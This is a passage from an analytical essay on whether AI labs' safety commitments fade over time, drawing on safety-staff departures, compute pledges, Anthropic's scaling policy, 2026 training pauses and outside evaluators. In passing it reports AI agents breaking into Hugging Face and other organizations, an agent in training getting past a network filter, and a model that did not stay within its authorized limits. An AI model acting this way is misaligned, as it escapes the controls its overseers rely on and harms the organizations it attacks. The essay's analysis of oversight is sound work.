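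Robinson's resignation in October 2026 is even harder to explain with LeCun's spiral. thezvi, himself very worried about extinction, writes that Robinson's concerns are mundane. Robinson oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches, and he says he never met a colleague at OpenAI who had kept aircraft flying safely or reactors from melting down. Joshua Achiam, formerly the company's chief futurist, called the critique substantial and correct, and said Robinson didn't arrive with fixed opinions about existential risk. The spiral also doesn't easily explain why Chloé Bakalar, who led OpenAI's work on ethics, left in the summer of 2026.

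The milder version may still explain some of what happened in 2024, when the people who left were overwhelmingly those concerned with superintelligence and the broader Safety Systems unit survived. OpenAI hasn't published how many people worked on present-day harms in any year, so nobody can say whether that group grew. Even if it did, its growth wouldn't show that the founding commitment lasted, because OpenAI's 2018 Charter is about AGI. A company that replaced research on controlling superintelligence with better chatbot filters might protect more people today, but its founding commitment would still have weakened by the Charter's standard.

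### Breach of confidentiality

OpenAI offers the simplest explanation for the three dismissals in autumn 2026, that the researchers broke the rules. It first said that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). A week later, after their letter, it claimed that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described and that it has never fired anyone for raising concerns (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*).

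OpenAI had reasons unrelated to safety to worry about leaks. Free Press Journal notes that, weeks earlier, police had arrested a man for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. The information at issue was the design of OpenAI's models, and other labs guard theirs too. Hindustan Times reports that when Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" in October, it told its own employees to share most things but not model architectures. So a lab that takes safety seriously might also fire people it believed had discussed architectures with an outsider.

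Korbak believes that OpenAI really fired him for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes his fear that the company would use the dismissals as a "pretext to pull back from METR". He was half right, since OpenAI did not break off the relationship but signed agreements with METR and three other outside assessors on 16 November. However, thezvi reports limits on what these assessors may publish. Apollo Research, for example, can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

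The letter contains some evidence against the view that OpenAI's character had been fading for years. Korbak and colleagues write that staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly until the week the three of them lost their jobs, and that this openness had existed since the company was founded. Three weeks earlier, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it let him say so. Fired employees have little reason to flatter their old employer, although these three were writing to its overseers and wanted to persuade them. If they are right, OpenAI's tolerance of internal criticism, at least, was still there in September 2026, two years after the biggest wave of exits.

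Breaches of confidentiality can't explain much of the overall loss. They could account for only the three dismissals of 2026 and two in April 2024, when OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Even if OpenAI was right in all five cases, nearly everyone else on the list chose to leave.

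### Three facts that would help most

It would help to know whether the lab replaced the people who left with others of equal standing, whether anyone can still stop a release, and where the leavers went. More resignation letters won't tell these explanations apart, because almost any of them could lead to the same letter.

| If the main cause was | Replacement of equal seniority | Authority to stop a release | Where leavers went |
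|---|---|---|---|
| Fading commitment | None, or someone junior | Gone, or on paper only | Anywhere |
| Moving work into research | A senior lead inside research | Unchanged | Mostly nowhere, since they stayed |
| More influence outside | Yes | Unchanged | Non-profits, auditors, government |
| Transfer to another lab | Yes, after a search | Unchanged | Safety jobs at rival labs |
| Struggle for control | Yes, someone close to the winners | Unchanged on paper | Rivals and new companies |
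| Dispute over risks | Yes, a specialist in present-day harms | Kept for present-day harms | Labs that worry about superintelligence |
| Breach of confidentiality | Yes | Unchanged | Wherever would hire them |

Replacement is the easiest to check, and OpenAI's record is mixed. Schulman, a co-founder, was as senior a successor to Leike as OpenAI could have found, but he left within three months. Nobody replaced Brundage, because OpenAI disbanded his team. In July 2026 Stan reported only an interim successor for Johannes Heidecke. A vacancy of a few months is ordinary, but it would look much worse if it lasted into 2027.

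Finding out where departing staff went takes more work, but the information is usually public on professional profiles. It is most useful for identifying transfers and moves to outside bodies. It is poor evidence of decay in a lab's commitment to safety, because people who leave disillusioned go to all kinds of places.

Authority to stop a release is the most informative of the three, because a fading commitment should weaken it and most of the rival explanations should not. Suppose safety staff lose the power to delay a launch at 60% of labs whose commitment is fading and at 10% of the others (both figures are invented). Losing it is then six times as likely at a lab whose commitment is fading. If an observer put the odds of a fading commitment at Kestrel at 2 to 1 after the wave of resignations, learning that its safety staff had lost this power would raise them to 12 to 1, or 92%. Learning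 that they had kept it would multiply the odds by 40%/90%, lowering them to slightly below even. A lab can keep the authority on its organization chart long after anyone dares to use it, so an outsider needs to know when someone last did.

### Exit, voice and the labs left behind

Departures are evidence about a lab's commitment, but they may also change it. The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of how. In his account, people in an organization that is getting worse can exit, as when a customer changes brands or an employee resigns, or use voice, which means trying to change the organization by complaining, arguing or organizing. Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice time to work.

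Hirschman saw that easy exit can weaken voice, because those who care most about quality are often the best at complaining and also the first to leave. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. Its most demanding customers switched to the road, and the railway could fall back on public money, so losing its critics did it little harm. A lab with fast-growing revenue and many applicants may be in a similar position, where a safety researcher's resignation has little effect on its work and leaves it with slightly less criticism in meetings.

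Employees can also gain influence by threatening to leave. In November 2023, the OpenAI employees who wanted Altman back threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was reinstated within days. It was probably the most effective threat of exit in the company's history, and it defeated the directors most concerned about safety. Safety staff have never had that kind of leverage. Kokotajlo's whole group of 30 was about 4% of the company.

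Safety staff can publicly criticize a lab as they leave, which combines exit with voice. Some people argue that this strengthens safety at the labs they leave, and Coxon's resignation is the best example. Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly backed much of what he had said, which Nolan presents as the difference from earlier resignations. thezvi calls the result a preference cascade, in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves discover that others share it and start to speak. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge in public attention that grew further when the labs' chief executives called for a slowdown. Resignations also serve as a warning to recruits. Lazzaro suggested in 2024 that a reputation for safety was becoming a factor in hiring. If so, a lab that drives away its safety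 staff will later find it harder to hire.

It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused. He told Hindustan Times that METR's report on the Hugging Face attack had shocked him, and the report would have alarmed many others even if he had stayed. Lab employees had also been calling for a slowdown in large numbers since July. His exit did little harm to Anthropic's safety work because he had only just joined it. When an experienced safety researcher leaves, the lab loses years of knowledge and someone who argued for safety internally, so the departure helps safety only if the publicity outweighs both losses. The dismissals at OpenAI a few weeks later may also have undone some of the effect, if former colleagues are as afraid to speak as Korbak reports.

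Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI in 2024 had a clearer result. The Decoder reports that after his refusal to sign the agreement not to criticize the company became public, Altman disowned the clause that threatened leavers' shares, saying he hadn't known about it and was embarrassed. Later leavers could presumably speak out with less financial risk as a result. Kokotajlo's departure is one of the 14 used to estimate the nine-month half-life, which counts it only as a loss, although it probably made OpenAI slightly easier to hold to its commitments.

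## Measure safety priorities separately from staff

As the example of the invented lab Kestrel showed, staff losses and safety priorities don't always change together. Checking whether they did requires evidence that doesn't depend on who resigned. Outsiders have estimated how many people the labs assign to safety and how much of their published research concerns it. Journalists have reported how much computing power one safety team received, and the labs' written promises are public. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their training, and OpenAI held back a model. These decisions are more direct evidence of what the labs will give up for safety.

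### Safety's share of the workforce

The best-known headcount comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives her figures as about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees (about 3.4%) at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI.

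Olson called this a rough estimate, and Mentat objects that nobody has defined what counts as a safety role. Alignment researchers, people who attack models to find flaws, content moderators and policy staff do quite different jobs. Daniel Kokotajlo counted 16 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI in August 2024, while Mentat puts the company's safety staff at roughly 200 in March 2026. It is far more likely that the larger count includes people who work on the harms of current products than that OpenAI multiplied its safety staff by twelve in 19 months.

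The number of safety staff also varies widely around the average. Mentat reports two or three at xAI, which would leave about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together. That seems low for two labs that publish so much safety research, so either Olson's count missed people or the OpenAI figure comes from a looser one.

A single count can't show a trend, but job advertisements hint at one. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research organization Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) sorted the labs' openings in early March 2026 by type of job. Sales and related jobs made up 28% of openings at OpenAI and 31% at Anthropic, up from 18% and 17% a year earlier. Research jobs made up 7% and 12%, respectively.

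Denain and Hutcheson didn't separate safety from other research. If a third of OpenAI's research openings were for safety, which is probably generous, safety would account for a little over 2% of its new jobs. A company that started with 3.4% of its staff in safety and doubled its workforce with that hiring mix would end up at about 2.9%. Mentat cites reports that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. The estimate is crude, because some safety jobs fall outside research and one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. But it suggests that safety's share of staff was falling quite slowly through dilution rather than collapsing.

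A lab can reverse that drift in weeks. In the autumn, Anthropic moved more than 100 people, about 2% of the company, into safety projects. If its share of staff working on safety had been near the average for the four labs, that one decision would have raised the share by more than half, for as long as the transfers last.

### Safety's share of published research

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) measures safety priorities by what the labs publish. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The author used Google's Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else, then rounded the safety probability to yes or no. For each company, the author fitted a curve to estimate the chance that an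 item published on a given date was about safety.

Anthropic's share fell, in what the author calls a "very robust downwards trend", while OpenAI's rose and DeepMind's rose slightly. The author concludes that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023, and that someone who looked only at recent work might rank it level with OpenAI.

If so, the priority given to safety and the retention of safety staff moved in opposite directions. OpenAI lost its best-known safety researchers but published proportionally more about safety, while Anthropic kept most of its own and published proportionally less. But there are good reasons to doubt this result, and they affect the two companies differently.

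The fall at Anthropic may come largely from where it publishes. The company puts many of its safety results only on a separate alignment site, which the count appears to have missed. The author also raises the possibility that its product teams published more as the business grew. Suppose Kestrel publishes 20 items a year, 12 of them about safety, and then adds ten posts about a new coding tool. Its safety share falls from 60% to 40%, even though its safety researchers are doing the same work as before.

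Secrecy could explain the rise at OpenAI. Frontier labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, because rivals would copy it. If a lab becomes more secretive about that work but stays open about safety, safety's share of its publications rises without any change in effort. DeepMind's share is lowered instead, because it publishes a lot of science that has little to do with its chatbots.

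The samples are also small. OpenAI's 59 posts over ten years average about six a year, so in a typical year one post moves the share by 17 percentage points. The method also gives a short blog post the same weight as a paper that took twenty people a year. The author suggests using preprints (papers posted before peer review) instead of company blogs.

For now, the publication counts are weak evidence about priorities. At most, they are slight evidence against the idea that OpenAI stopped doing safety research after 2024.

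### The promise of 20% of computing power

Computing power is a better measure of a lab's safety priorities than headcount or papers, because labs never have enough of it and safety teams compete with product teams for the same chips. When OpenAI launched its Superalignment team in July 2023, it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The 20% promise was vague. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes someone familiar with the team who said that OpenAI never gave the team a clear way to calculate the amount. The promise could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or even 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth.

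On any of these readings, the promise covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, not of what it would buy later. If the company's computing power doubled every year (an invented rate), then on the most generous reading the team's fixed amount would fall from 20% of the total to 10% after one year and 2.5% by July 2026, when the fourth year began. On the reading of 5% a year, it would be about 0.6% by then. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while the team's share fell to an eighth of its original size.

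OpenAI doesn't seem to have kept its 20% pledge at all. A half-dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that its computing budget never came close to 20%. OpenAI reviewed budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but its leaders routinely turned the team's requests down. The sources said Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas. It had about 25 people left when OpenAI closed it. OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

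The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting computing power started. Five said that it got worse after the fight over Sam Altman's job in November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, the only member with enough standing to win arguments over chips, lost his influence. On that account, the commitment depended on one person and weakened months before he formally left. The other source said that the team had been short of computing power from the start. If that is right, "decay" is the wrong word, because OpenAI's practice never matched its promise.

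This evidence isn't fully independent of the departures either. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and people who had worked with the team probably shared many of the complaints Jan Leike made when he resigned. Still, they described specific budgets and refusals, which OpenAI could have contradicted with figures if it had them.

Nobody has been able to make the same check since, even with Anthropic's prospectus for its stock market listing, the most detailed accounts a frontier lab has published. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic doesn't disclose how it divides the total, so safety's share could be large or tiny. A 20% promise like OpenAI's would have cost Anthropic about $1.8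 billion in those six months, which may help explain why labs no longer make such promises.

### OpenAI's mission and its new legal duties

The tax filing that dropped "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement also dropped the company's description of itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ebrahim, in *In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*, reads the two deletions together as a sign that the company now ranks profit above safety.

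The timing partly supports him. OpenAI filed the new wording in late 2025, around the time it became a more conventional business. Under an October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, a non-profit foundation kept about 26% of a new for-profit company, whose investors now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their profits.

But the same agreement gave safety more legal backing than the old mission statement, which appeared in a tax filing and bound nobody in particular. An attorney general can enforce the agreement. It gave a safety committee of the foundation's board powers that could include stopping a release. The foundation also appoints all of the for-profit company's directors, who must consider only the mission, and not money, when they decide questions of safety and security.

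Ebrahim doubts that these duties will do much. All but one of the directors sit on both boards, so they would mostly be overseeing themselves. Their duty to consider only the mission also doesn't explicitly cover safety, because the mission no longer mentions it. The shorter mission probably still rules out a clear catastrophe, since an AI system that kills people plainly doesn't benefit "all of humanity". It is much less help with, say, a one-in-a-thousand risk of catastrophe, which a director could honestly think worth taking for the benefits.

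The wording of the mission and the legal duties behind it therefore changed in opposite directions. The duties are stronger evidence than the wording, but they will matter only if the committee acts on them.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a more demanding promise in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the early versions, it would hold back a model unless safeguards reduced the danger to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that framework with a third version that dropped the unconditional promise (Anthropic, 2026).

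Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, gives the company's reasons, describing the difficulty as a collective action problem. The danger to the world depends on what all developers do, so if one careful company stopped while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

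The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The difference is clearest for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic says a model would cross this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic promises that it would then run ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish reports that outsiders can review. Its much stronger recommendation for the industry is that a developer should show that even a malicious insider, including the chief executive, couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe.

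Anthropic therefore promises to carry out certain activities but only recommends results. A company could complete every activity and still have a model that isn't safe enough, which would have been a reason to stop under the old policy. Anthropic describes its more detailed plans, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, as "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade itself.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) does add a requirement for regular Risk Reports, with some outside review, that explain why the company believes a model's benefits justify its risks. It also came with an appendix on commitments related to competitors, and Anthropic says it will follow the industry standard where it can be confident that its rivals do too. This is a reasonable answer to a collective action problem if somebody can check what the rivals are doing. Until somebody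 can, nothing obliges Anthropic to follow the standard, and every other lab can make the same argument.

Reactions were less hostile than one might expect. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI argued that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice, but worried that other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher about the substance in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thought Anthropic was giving up on hard barriers to release and would now rely on arguments that it found reasonable itself, though he still preferred that it retreat openly rather than silently.

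Whether dropping the pledge counts as imprint decay depends on what the imprint was. Anthropic made the pledge two years after its founding, and by then the founders had already argued that safety research needs a lab that can build the most powerful models. An unconditional promise to stop is hard to reconcile with that belief. Dropping it may have brought the policy closer to the founders' original reasoning, as Shaya Zarkesh's account of the company also suggests. Even if so, it let down anyone who joined, invested or held back criticism because of the pledge.

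Anthropic reasons that safety needs rules for the whole industry, so its commitment can also be tested by what it asks of lawmakers. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been quietly circulating. Under the bill, the government could stop a training run only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved the case and persuaded a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent. The order would expire after 45 days. The bill would also bar states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports. Wiblin wonders whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would be enough to win such an order.

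Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a public exchange in October in which Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record to the policy advocate Nathan Calvin. Amodei pointed to Anthropic's support for SB 53 (a California law on AI safety) and for export controls, its strict filtering of biological questions, a delay to its Mythos model and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Calvin's list included the new scaling policy, the draft bill, enormous spending on computing power and a letter to Congress that played down its models' break-ins. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples involved substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them. Both lists seem accurate, and an observer who saw only one would badly misjudge the company.

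### How long the promises lasted

Three specific promises have now ended. OpenAI's pledge of computing power lasted ten months, if it was ever in force. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29 months. OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that came close to AGI lasted about eight years.

The order in which the pledges ended suggests that more demanding pledges end sooner. The pledge that required OpenAI to give up chips every quarter ended first. The one that required nothing until a rival came close to AGI lasted longest, and OpenAI dropped it when that prospect no longer looked remote. Three cases can't establish a pattern, and because all three are broken promises, their average wouldn't show how long promises last in general. But they fit the earlier point that a founding feature needs more defenders the more a lab must give up to keep it.

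Frequent revisions also complicate measurement. Anthropic published four versions of its policy in the 29 months before its February 2026 rewrite, and five from that February through July, including the rewrite. A coder who checks only whether a policy still exists would record no change.

### What the labs gave up in 2026

The evidence so far concerns staff, papers and promises. In the summer and autumn of 2026, the two companies with the most to lose also accepted delays.

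After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks in August. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then announced a pause in all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

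Days later, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorized to do. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Customers waited between two and seven weeks longer than planned, depending on when in October GPT-6.1 Astra would have come out. The delay is consistent with either a quick repair or a lowered standard.

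In August, after disclosing that its models had breached three organizations during tests, Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In the autumn, it delayed training its next frontier model. The company's prospectus attributes the delay to security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

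This delay is odd given the company's written position. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports as a main finding that Anthropic will not slow the frontier on its own, and that it plays down to investors how much it is willing to give up for safety. Yet Anthropic had just slowed itself. It withdrew a promise to pause in February, but by the autumn it was pausing anyway. OpenAI did the reverse in 2023, when it promised a large amount of computing power and didn't deliver it. Anyone who judged the two labs by their documents alone would have underestimated Anthropic's commitment to safety and overestimated OpenAI's.

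### Outside evaluators and the employees' letter

The labs also began to give outsiders access. The testing organization Apollo Research makes the technical case for this in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argues that outside testers usually see only the finished model, shortly before release, while the attack on Hugging Face came from a much earlier stage. Some of the worst risks arise when a company uses a model internally, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Testers would need about the same access as employees to see any of this.

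Apollo Research is one of the four assessors named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes four questions for its team, all about whether models try to undermine the people who train and control them, and whether anyone would be able to tell. OpenAI decides the scope of the access, but Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits it worked under, so outsiders should be able to find out if OpenAI later narrows the access.

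More than 1,300 employees put pressure on the labs from within by signing the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Even if all 373 safety staff in Olson's count had signed, more than 900 signatures would have come from engineers, salespeople, managers and others, or from the staff of smaller labs. Commitment to safety, or at least worry about it, seems to extend well beyond the companies' safety teams.

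This fits the earlier suspicion that engineers may hold the founding commitment too. If they do, a lab can lose half its safety team and keep most of the people who care about safety. But signing a letter is easy, and this one shows what employees want, not what their managers will agree to. Nobody circulated a similar letter in 2021, so we can't tell from this one whether concern has grown or shrunk.

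### Old commitment, new one or reaction

These events have at least three possible explanations. The labs' founding commitment may have survived and reappeared when the danger became obvious. The shock of 2026 may have opened a second formative period, of the kind Marquis and Tilcsik describe, and left a new imprint. Or the companies may only have been reacting to incidents, lawsuits and bad publicity, in which case they will return to normal when the pressure eases.

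Most of what OpenAI did looks like a reaction to incidents or outside pressure. Both of its training pauses followed incidents, and even a lab with no special commitment to safety would probably stop training for two weeks after its software had attacked another company. OpenAI says its assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that the leading labs signed in September. ITPro reports that California's attorney general cites 80 incidents of lost control in his lawsuit against the company.

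Shelving GPT-6.1 is harder to explain that way, because the model had failed an internal test, and a working safety commitment should more or less lead a lab to hold back a model that fails. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve it, since customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions. OpenAI's decision to delay parts of Astra's development after the "Critical" cyber rating is better evidence that the commitment survives. The framework behind that rating has stayed in place after its first two managers moved on and, if the Financial Times is right, after its team was disbanded.

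At Anthropic, the six-week delay is the most informative event because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. If he is right, it is the closest thing on this record to a lab making a sacrifice for safety without an immediate reason. But the delay came a few months after Anthropic's own break-ins and weeks before its stock market listing, which gave the company other motives to avoid an accident.

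No one can yet tell whether the labs' recent changes are a new imprint or a reaction to pressure, because that depends on whether they last once the pressure has gone. The founders of Zeiss built their habits into jobs and rules, whereas a pause leaves nothing in place when it ends. Apollo's four months at OpenAI end in March 2027. If OpenAI renews the arrangement with wider access in a year with little pressure, that would be much stronger evidence of a new imprint than the original announcement. Similar checks are whether the staff Anthropic moved to safety projects stay there, and how a lab responds the next time its model fails a test while a rival is ahead.

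The table rates each measure by how well it shows a change in priorities, not by how certain the facts are. OpenAI's edit to its mission statement, for example, is beyond dispute but is weak evidence about its decisions.

| Measure | Direction | Reliability as evidence of priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of staff, four labs | Probably drifting down until mid-2026; up at Anthropic in the autumn | Low: one count, with no definition of safety staff |
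| Safety's share of publications | Up at OpenAI, slightly up at DeepMind, down at Anthropic | Low: small samples, and labs keep capabilities research secret |
| Computing power for safety | Far below the 20% OpenAI promised in 2023–24; unknown since | Medium for 2023–24, from anonymous but specific sources; none since |
| OpenAI's mission statement | Down: no mention of safety in the filing for 2024 | Low: wording only |
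| OpenAI's legal duties on safety | Up since October 2025 | Low until the committee visibly uses its powers |
| Anthropic's scaling policy | Down on the promise to pause, up on public reporting | Medium: the text is clear, but Anthropic later paused without a promise |
| Anthropic's lobbying | Mixed | Medium: costly positions on both sides |
| Paused training | Up at both companies in 2026 | Medium: real costs, but mostly after incidents |
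| Shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Up, though a successor followed within two months | Medium to high: a failed test changed a decision |
| Outside evaluators at OpenAI | Up from November 2026 | Low so far: short terms and limited access |
| Employees' letter | Unknown: no earlier letter to compare | Low for company decisions, higher for staff opinion |

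## Apply the estimate to the value of shaping a lab early

If a donor persuades a small lab to adopt a safety rule it wouldn't otherwise have adopted, the benefit depends on how much good the rule does each year and how long the lab follows it. A loss rate helps estimate how long the lab will follow the rule, but it leaves out any part of the donor's influence that never fades.

### The arithmetic of a fading influence

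Let *v* be the good that the influence does in a year at full strength. If it weakens at a constant rate *r*, its strength after *t* years is exp(−rt), and adding up all the years gives

total = v / r

The influence is worth as much as full-strength influence that lasts 1/*r* years and then vanishes. With a half-life of one year, *r* is 0.69, so the total is about 1.4 years of full influence.

Now suppose that a share *k* of the influence lasts as long as the lab does, as the habit of precision did at Zeiss. If the lab exists for *T* years, then

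total = (1 − k)v/r + kvT

The table gives the total, in years of full influence, for a lab that lasts 50 years.

| Half-life of the fading part | Loss rate per year | Nothing lasts | 10% lasts | 25% lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.69 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 13.6 |
| 3 years | 0.23 | 4.3 | 8.9 | 15.7 |
| 10 years | 0.07 | 14.4 | 18.0 | 23.3 |

(The formula lets the fading part run on after the lab has closed, which inflates the bottom row by up to 3%.)

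A tenfold longer half-life makes the influence ten times as valuable if all of it eventually fades, but only 1.7 times as valuable if a quarter of it lasts. With a half-life of one year and 10% of the influence lasting, doubling the half-life adds the equivalent of 1.3 years of full influence, while doubling the lasting share to 20% adds almost five.

This depends on the decay being fast or the lab being long-lived. At a half-life of one year, a lasting 10% adds up to more than the fading 90% after 13 years. At a half-life of ten years, that takes 130 years, so over 50 years the decay rate still matters more. But the half-life estimated from Daniel Kokotajlo's count of OpenAI's safety staff is about nine months, which is at the fast end.

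We can learn very little about the remainder from departures. If influence follows staff exactly, 16/30 of it was left after eight months. A curve with no remainder and a half-life of nine months gives a total of about 1.1 years. A second curve, with a remainder of 20% and the rest halving every six months, gives 10.6 years. A third, with a remainder of 40%, gives about 20 years. All three fit the count, yet the largest total is nearly 20 times the smallest.

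A longer series of headcounts wouldn't settle the question either. Hardly anyone works at one company for 50 years, so the share of original staff still there is always close to zero by then. Whatever part of the commitment lasts has to be in what they leave behind, such as trained successors, procedures and legal duties.

The stakes may also grow. If *v* rises at a rate *g* below *r*, the total becomes v/(r − g). With a half-life of one year and stakes that double every two years, the total is 2.9 years' worth of the initial *v* instead of 1.4. If the stakes grow as fast as the influence fades, the influence does the same amount of good every year for as long as the lab exists.

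### Soft glass

The philosopher William MacAskill made the best-known case for acting early in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares history to molten glass, which people can shape now but which may cool and set. He calls the pattern "early plasticity, later rigidity". One of his examples is the US Constitution, which Americans amended eleven times in its first six years and only once in the last fifty.

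MacAskill assesses a long-term change by its significance (how good it is while it lasts), its persistence (how long it lasts) and its contingency (whether it would have happened anyway). Significance and persistence correspond roughly to *v* and 1/r. The formulas above leave out contingency, which matters a lot for labs. An adviser who urged Anthropic's founders to write safety into their documents in 2021 would probably have changed little, since they had left OpenAI to build that kind of company. The same adviser might have changed more at OpenAI in 2015, where safety was one aim among several.

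But a more contingent rule will probably fade faster. If the founders would never have written it themselves, fewer people are likely to defend it once the adviser has gone.

If institutions do become harder to change as they age, their loss rates should fall over time, and a constant rate would understate how much early influence lasts. The labs don't show this pattern yet, since Anthropic revised its scaling policy more often in 2026 than in the years before, but they may still be too young to show it. MacAskill was also writing about whole societies, and even there Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of his claims contentious: that society is fairly plastic now, that people can shape its future values, and that early plasticity gives way to rigidity.

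An earlier paper by MacAskill, *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), seems to point the other way. He asks whether this is the most influential time ever, meaning the time when spending a given amount directly does the most expected good, and describes two views on which it might be. On the "Time of Perils" view, humanity has acquired the means to destroy itself and hasn't yet learned to control them. On the "Value Lock-In" view, some technology, most likely AI smarter than people, will let whoever is in charge at the time preserve their values indefinitely.

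MacAskill finds strong arguments that this century is unusually influential, but thinks it is quite unlikely to be the most influential. He concludes that people who want to do the most good, no matter when or for whom, should generally invest their money for later. At a real return of 5% a year, it would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. In *The hinge of history hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) replies that the definition of "influential" is ambiguous in important ways, and criticizes both of MacAskill's arguments against this century being the most influential.

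The two positions are compatible, because the glass can be soft today and just as soft or softer later. MacAskill's definition also takes into account that influence depends on knowledge, which the metaphor leaves out. A donor in 2015 could have shaped OpenAI far more cheaply than anyone can now, but knew much less about which rules would matter. In his example, someone with a 60% chance of spending a sum well should pass it to a later person with an 80% chance, even at some cost. Several of OpenAI's critics now blame ideas it has held since its early years, including gradual deployment and staying at the cutting edge. A harmful influence that lasts has a negative *v*, so a larger remainder means more harm.

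### Drift as a discount rate

Donors who invest their money to give later face the same problem as donors who shape a lab early. The money may last while the goals of the people in charge of it change, which the literature calls value drift.

The economist Philip Trammell makes the fullest argument for waiting in *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020), concluding that on standard assumptions patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. Value drift counts against waiting, and the usual way to include it is to subtract the yearly risk of losing the money from its growth rate. In *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy*, a 1% risk reduces a return of 5.2% to 4.2%. This is the same subtraction as r − g for a lab, with the signs reversed.

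In Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’…*, Trammell said he had briefly looked at foundations and similar institutions from roughly the past thousand years. He estimated a "very tentative" rate of 0.5% a year for drift and confiscation together, so the institutions lasted about 200 years on average. At that rate, an influence has a half-life of 139 years and adds up to the equivalent of 200 years at full strength, compared with about one year at the rate of OpenAI's 2024 departures.

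The 0.5% estimate isn't suitable for an AI lab. It covers only institutions that set out to last and had fairly well-defined values, and Trammell excluded family trusts, which had done badly. An endowed foundation, unlike an AI lab, doesn't need customers. The institutions still available to study are also disproportionately the ones that survived.

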